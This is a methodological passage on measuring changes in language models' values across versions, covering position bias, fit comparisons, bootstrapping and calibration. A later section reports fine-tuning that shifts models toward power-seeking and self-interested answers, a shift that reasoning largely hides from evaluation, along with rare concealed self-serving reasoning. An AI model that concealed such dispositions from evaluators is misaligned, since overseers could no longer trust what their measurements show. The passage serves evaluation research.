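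Choice models in economics contain the same term under another name. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked language models to book hotel rooms for a user. Each of 240 questions described two rooms that differed in price, view, floor and four other features, and the model answered "A" or "B" at temperature zero. They fitted a choice model in which the log-odds depend on the differences between the rooms plus a constant for the second room. They then swapped the order of the rooms and fitted the choice model again.

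| Model | Constant, original order | Constant, rooms swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.98 | −1.93 |
| GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.42 | −2.89 |

A negative constant means a bias towards the first room. Llama's −1.98 means it would pick the first of two identical rooms 88 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's first constant was indistinguishable from zero, but its second constant implies that it would pick the second of two identical rooms 70 per cent of the time, so a single fit of this size gives only a rough estimate. The first room was always labelled "Scenario A", so the constant combines position bias and label bias, and separating them would require a second term for the label.

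### When the answers determine the bias

Some sets of questions can't determine $b$, no matter how many answers a researcher collects. Cai and colleagues give an exact condition that a researcher can check before asking any questions. Each value is a point, and each question form is a line between the two values it compares. Every value must be connected to the others, directly or through a chain of lines. At least one closed loop of lines must also have a nonzero total, where each step around the loop adds 1 if the question printed the value the step starts from first, and subtracts 1 if it printed that value second.

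This is because margins cancel around a loop. From privacy to care to creativity and back to privacy, the three utility differences sum to zero, so the log-odds sum to $b$ times the loop's total. A pair shown in both orders is the shortest loop, with a total of 2. If $b$ is constant, one such pair is enough to identify it for the whole list, although the estimate then depends entirely on that pair.

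Comparing every value with one reference, and always printing the reference second, fails this test. The graph of comparisons is a star, which has no loops. Each log-odds equals $s_i - s_{\text{ref}} + b$, and no number of answers can separate $b$ from the utility of the reference. Suppose the reference is "no change", with a utility of zero, and an outcome has a utility of −0.4. If $b$ rises from 0 to 1 in the newer version, the outcome's measured utility becomes +0.6. The measured utilities of the other outcomes also rise by 1, so the model seems to like every outcome on the list more. The outcomes keep their order, but the ratios between their utilities change.

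A design with many comparison loops can also fail to separate bias change from value change. If a study compares only human interests with AI interests and always prints the human interest first, each loop alternates between the two groups, so the position bias sums to zero around it. A growing bias towards the first option then looks exactly like a growing preference for humans over AI systems.

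A complete design in which the order never changes passes the test, but its estimate of $b$ is correct only if the preferences are transitive. For example, suppose the list is privacy, care, creativity, and the earlier value is always printed first. The loop through all three has a total of 1, so $b$ equals the log-odds for privacy over care, plus those for care over creativity, minus those for privacy over creativity. A model with no position bias might have a mild cycle, choosing privacy over care, care over creativity, and creativity over privacy 62 per cent of the time each. The three log-odds are then 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which gives $b = 1.5$ and utilities of −1 for privacy, 0 for care and +1 for creativity. The fit is perfect, but it shows a strong position bias and a clear ranking when the model has neither.

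Chawla and colleagues found violations of transitivity in nearly every test they ran on open-weight models, so this is a practical risk. Showing each pair in both orders removes it. The rates would then be 62 per cent in either order, the estimate of $b$ would be zero, and the cycle would make the ranking fit badly.

Even a sound design can fail to give finite estimates if the answers are too one-sided. If a model always picks the first option, $b$ grows without limit during fitting and the data don't determine the utilities. Reusens and colleagues saw this with Llama 3.2 3B. They saw another form of the problem when they told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student on a tight budget. It always chose the cheaper room, so the data gave no finite estimate of the price effect. Temperature zero makes this more likely in a value survey because each form yields the same answer every time. Sampling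 at temperature 1 is the best remedy. A prior that pulls all estimates towards zero also keeps them finite, but how much it pulls depends on how extreme the answers are, which can differ between versions.

### Four fits for two versions

With data from both versions, a researcher can fit the formula under four assumptions and see which one the answers need. For $N$ values:

| Assumption | Utilities | Bias | Free parameters |
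|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | shared | shared | $N$ |
| Only the bias changed | shared | one for each version | $N+1$ |
| Only the values changed | one set for each version | shared | $2N-1$ |
| Both changed | one set for each version | one for each version | $2N$ |

Each of the other assumptions is a special case of the last, so the last always fits the data at least as well. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than the extra parameters would produce by chance. A simpler model's misfit is twice the amount by which its log-likelihood falls below that of the fullest model. Adding one unnecessary parameter lowers the misfit by more than 3.8 only about 5 per cent of the time.

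In an invented example, a team compares privacy with care 200 times in each version, but a bug puts privacy first in 150 of the questions.

| | Older version chose privacy | Newer version chose privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy first | 68 of 150 (45%) | 104 of 150 (69%) |
| Care first | 22 of 50 (44%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Total | 90 of 200 (45%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |

The four fits give a different result from the totals. In the totals, privacy has overtaken care, and chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

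| Assumption | Free parameters | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 2 | 22.4 |
| Only the bias changed | 3 | 0.03 |
| Only the values changed | 3 | 15.3 |
| Both changed | 4 | 0 |

To test for a change in values, the team should compare the fit where only the bias changes with the fit where both change. Giving each version its own utilities lowers the misfit by 0.03, which is negligible. To test for a change in bias, it should compare the fit where only the values change with the fit where both change. Giving each version its own bias lowers the misfit by 15.3. In the fit where both change, care is ahead by 0.21 in the older version and 0.17 in the newer one, while $b$ rises from 0.03 to 0.98.

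The order of these tests matters. If the team had started from a model in which nothing changed and first tested whether separate utilities improved the fit, they would have found an improvement of 7.1, significant at the 1 per cent level. They would then have reported a value change, because only the utilities were free to absorb the effect of the bias.

With 20 values, the general test for value change spreads its power over 19 extra parameters and can easily miss a shift in one value. A test of a single margin, such as privacy against care, has more power to detect a change in that margin. The team has to choose the pair before looking at the results, because 20 values make 190 pairs, and the pair with the largest reversal will often look significant by chance.

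### Decisiveness and wording

A version can become more decisive without changing its priorities, for instance because the developer altered its reasoning setting. In the four fits this looks like a value change, since every margin grows. A scale term $\lambda$ separates the two cases:

$$\ln\frac{P_v(i \text{ over } j)}{P_v(j \text{ over } i)} = \lambda_v\,(s_i - s_j) + b_v\,o_{ij} .$$

The utilities are the same for both versions, and $\lambda$ is 1 for the older one. A $\lambda$ of 2 for the newer version doubles all its margins. This fit has $N+2$ parameters and lies between "only the bias changed" and "both changed". If it does about as well as the fullest fit, both versions have the same ranking, and the newer one follows it more firmly or less firmly than the older one. The fit needs at least three values, because two values give only one margin, and a larger margin could come from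 a change in either $\lambda$ or the utilities.

Decisiveness also affects how to read $b$, because the pull on the log-odds scale is $m/s$, and a narrower width raises it even if the susceptibility stays the same. In the hotel study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a larger constant than Llama 3.3 70B (−2.42 against −1.98), but it was also far more sensitive to price. Dividing each constant by the price effect that Reusens and colleagues report gives the discount that would cancel the pull of the first slot. On rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, this is about HK$960 for Llama and about HK$100 for Gemini. To judge whether a version has become more biased, researchers should compare $b/\lambda$, which measures the pull relative to the model's own preferences.

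Wording needs its own term too. If a study uses several wordings for each value, the formula can give each wording its own deviation:

$$\ln\frac{P_v(i \text{ over } j)}{P_v(j \text{ over } i)} = (s_{i,v} + w_{ik,v}) - (s_{j,v} + w_{jl,v}) + b_v\,o_{ij} ,$$

where $w_{ik,v}$ is the pull of wording $k$ of value $i$ in version $v$. Estimating each $w$ freely would leave nothing to distinguish it from the utility. A random effect instead treats the $w$ as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and estimates the spread of that distribution. Part of each $w$ is the same in both versions and cancels from the comparison. The part that is new in each version does not, and the fit uses its spread to widen the margin of error around every change in utility.

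With one wording per value, the random effect can't be estimated from the data. Xu and colleagues show the same failure in a similar problem, measuring AI judges' preference for elaborate answers. In 48 sets of real judgments, every possible strength of that preference fitted the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Software still prints an estimate, but it is determined by the prior. The usual prior in effect assumes that elaborate answers are no better or worse than plain ones. The equivalent in value tracking would be to assume that values worded as prohibitions matter as much to the model as the others, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

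The log-likelihood was the same for every strength until Xu and colleagues wrote the same content in both a terse and an elaborate form. It then differed by 172.7 between strengths. A tracking study can use the same approach by writing each value both as a prohibition and as a positive aim.

The hotel study had no such pairs. It estimated the order effect and averaged over both orders, but neither step corrects for the length of a description. When Reusens and colleagues cut the text about access to the hotel club to a bare mention, the amount Llama would pay for it fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Adding a sentence or two about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value Gemini put on a harbour view and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a better view is worth more and the breakfast and cocktails cut from the club's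 description are part of its appeal.

Whatever software is used, the random effect also assumes that the effects of a value's wordings vary in direction and average out. If all four wordings of privacy sound legalistic and the newer version has become less likely to choose legalistic options, the shared part of that change lowers privacy's estimated utility.

### Counting wordings instead of calls

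The likelihood-ratio test assumes that all answers are independent, but answers to the same question aren't independent of each other, so the test finds too many changes. In simulations with pair-specific quirks, Cai and colleagues found that margins of error that assumed independence became too narrow as the data grew. When they treated all of a model's answers on one pair as a single cluster, 93 to 96 per cent of their 95 per cent intervals contained the true value.

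Bootstrapping is a simple way to account for clusters. A researcher resamples the data with replacement, refits everything, repeats this thousands of times and looks at how much the results vary. The researcher should resample wordings rather than single calls, because resampling calls would keep the same wordings in every sample and so ignore the clusters. If a study has ten wordings for each value, each round draws ten with replacement for every value. The researcher then weights each comparison by the number of times its first wording was drawn multiplied by the number of times its second was drawn. Both model versions must use the same draws, so that whatever they share still cancels.

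The analysis should draw the values as well as the wordings when a claim extends to values the study left out, as "The newer version's values have shifted" does. "Privacy has overtaken care" is about two named values, so only the wordings should vary.

The method works poorly with few wordings. Four wordings allow only 35 different samples, and the margins of error the method gives for an average are about 13 per cent too narrow.

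Kaplan follows the same rule when testing for changes in behaviour. Each question has six paraphrases, and he resamples by question 10,000 times. Correlation between paraphrases increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold, so treating paraphrases as independent would have made some margins of error too small by a factor of about 1.7.

### Null runs, known doses and bounds on "no change"

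A test can still go wrong if its assumptions fail in a way nobody anticipated. To guard against this, Kaplan calibrates the whole measurement as a laboratory calibrates a scale. He checks it against itself and against known weights, then states how small a difference it can detect. His study uses free-text replies, which another model classifies as aligned or not, but the procedure also applies to forced choices.

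**The null run.** Kaplan tested each set-up (a model with its fine-tuning and settings) twice. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept resources that its task doesn't need, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 set-ups, as expected by chance. In forced-choice tracking, a null run should repeat the whole procedure, including any adaptive choice of pairs, and end with a second ranking. Same-prompt repeat rates don't replace this run, because they describe single answers. The null run should also span different days and servers. Kaplan found that the unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between server instances.

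Kaplan produced changes of known strength by training two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice. Each training run used 6,000 questions, with a harmful share between 0 and 100 per cent. He always compared the results with the model trained only on correct answers, because training itself has side effects. With reasoning off, for example, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on correct advice alone.

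A team needs to check its value tracker on both a deliberate change in values and a deliberate change in bias, since the tracker's purpose is to tell them apart. To change values, the team could fine-tune a model to favour care over privacy and check that the tracker detects a value change. Adding bias requires no training. Cai and colleagues added to their data artificial judges that picked the first answer 90 per cent of the time, regardless of its content. A team can replace a random fifth of one model version's answers with whichever option came first, and the tracker should then show a change only in bias.

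A fit that treats position bias as a constant $b$ on the log-odds scale may give the wrong margins when a model occasionally answers by slot. Suppose a random 20 per cent of answers are replaced with whichever option is in the first slot. In a tied pair, each option is then chosen 60 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second, so $b$ is 0.4. In a pair with a margin of 3, the preferred option is chosen 96 and 76 per cent of the time, which gives a $b$ of 1.0 and a margin of only 2.2. The fits may therefore report a change in decisiveness that did not happen. Planting a known bias in the data can reveal this problem before the results are published.

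**Bounds on "no change".** A test may find no change because none occurred or because the test is too weak to detect it. Kaplan reports two numbers, the minimum detectable drift and the equivalence bound. The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 stems, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems. The equivalence bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 per cent interval of the measured change.

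In the privacy and care example, the margin changed by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.25. The 90 per cent interval runs from −0.36 to +0.46, so the equivalence bound is 0.46. Care's lead was only about 0.2, so the data don't rule out that privacy overtook care, though they give no evidence that it did.

A bound is most convincing if the team decides in advance how small a change must be to count as no change. Kaplan used 5 percentage points as a reference, but concedes that he didn't choose it before taking the measurements. For rankings, the natural threshold is the gap between neighbouring values, since a change smaller than the gap can't reorder them.

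### The shift that reasoning hid

Calibration applies only to the settings of the test, and Kaplan's main result shows how much this limit matters. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often Qwen gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest, compared with the model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
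| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The null result at 75 per cent with reasoning on had a tight equivalence bound of about 3 points. However, the model's internal activations were consistent with the results with reasoning off. At 75 per cent, a measure associated with power-seeking had moved 71 per cent of the way to its value in the fully harmful model.

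A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In a separate experiment on the 75 per cent model, the change was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens. Kaplan checked whether the model was reasoning its way to a self-serving position and then concealing it, and found this in under 2 per cent of replies. He offers three other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. It also raises every version's score to near the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences, though Kaplan notes that this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

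Kaplan concludes that the change in disposition was there all along. If only the answers users receive matter, a change that the model's reasoning corrects is unimportant while reasoning stays on, but operators often shorten it or switch it off to save money. Kaplan tested small models with free-text questions, so the size of the effect in forced choices is unknown. Most value surveys use single-letter answers, which are close to his condition without reasoning, and a survey that lets the model think first may well produce a different history of the same versions.

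### Reading an observed rank change

Suppose a newer version of a model ranks privacy above care, while the older version ranked care above privacy. The first of the following steps to fail determines the verdict.

1. **Compare like with like.** Check that both versions answered the same pairs, in the same orders and wordings, with the same settings and roughly the same share of readable answers. If they didn't, refit both on the questions they have in common.
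2. **Compare the change with the null runs.** If two runs of one version swap privacy and care about as often as not, the pair is a tie and the change means nothing.
3. **Check that the design can reveal the bias.** If no pair appears in both orders, run a sample of pairs again in reverse, on both versions if the older one is still available. If it isn't, the cause of the change may stay unknown.
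4. **Run the four fits.** If separate utilities add nothing once each version has its own $b$, report a change in bias, or no detectable change if separate values of $b$ add nothing either. Give the equivalence bound for the margin between privacy and care in both cases.
5. **Try the scale term.** If one common scale explains the change in the utilities, report that the version became more or less decisive. A true reversal of privacy and care can't come from a positive scale.
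6. **Resample the wordings.** If the reversal disappears in many of the samples, or depends on a single wording, report a change in response to wording and name the wording.
7. **Repeat the test with the other reasoning setting.** If the reversal appears in only one, report it for that setting.

If the reversal still appears after all seven steps, that is good evidence that the version now ranks privacy above care, under these wordings and in this context. Even if the ranking didn't change, steps 3, 4 and 7 are worth running, because a change in bias can cancel out a change in values, or reasoning can hide it.
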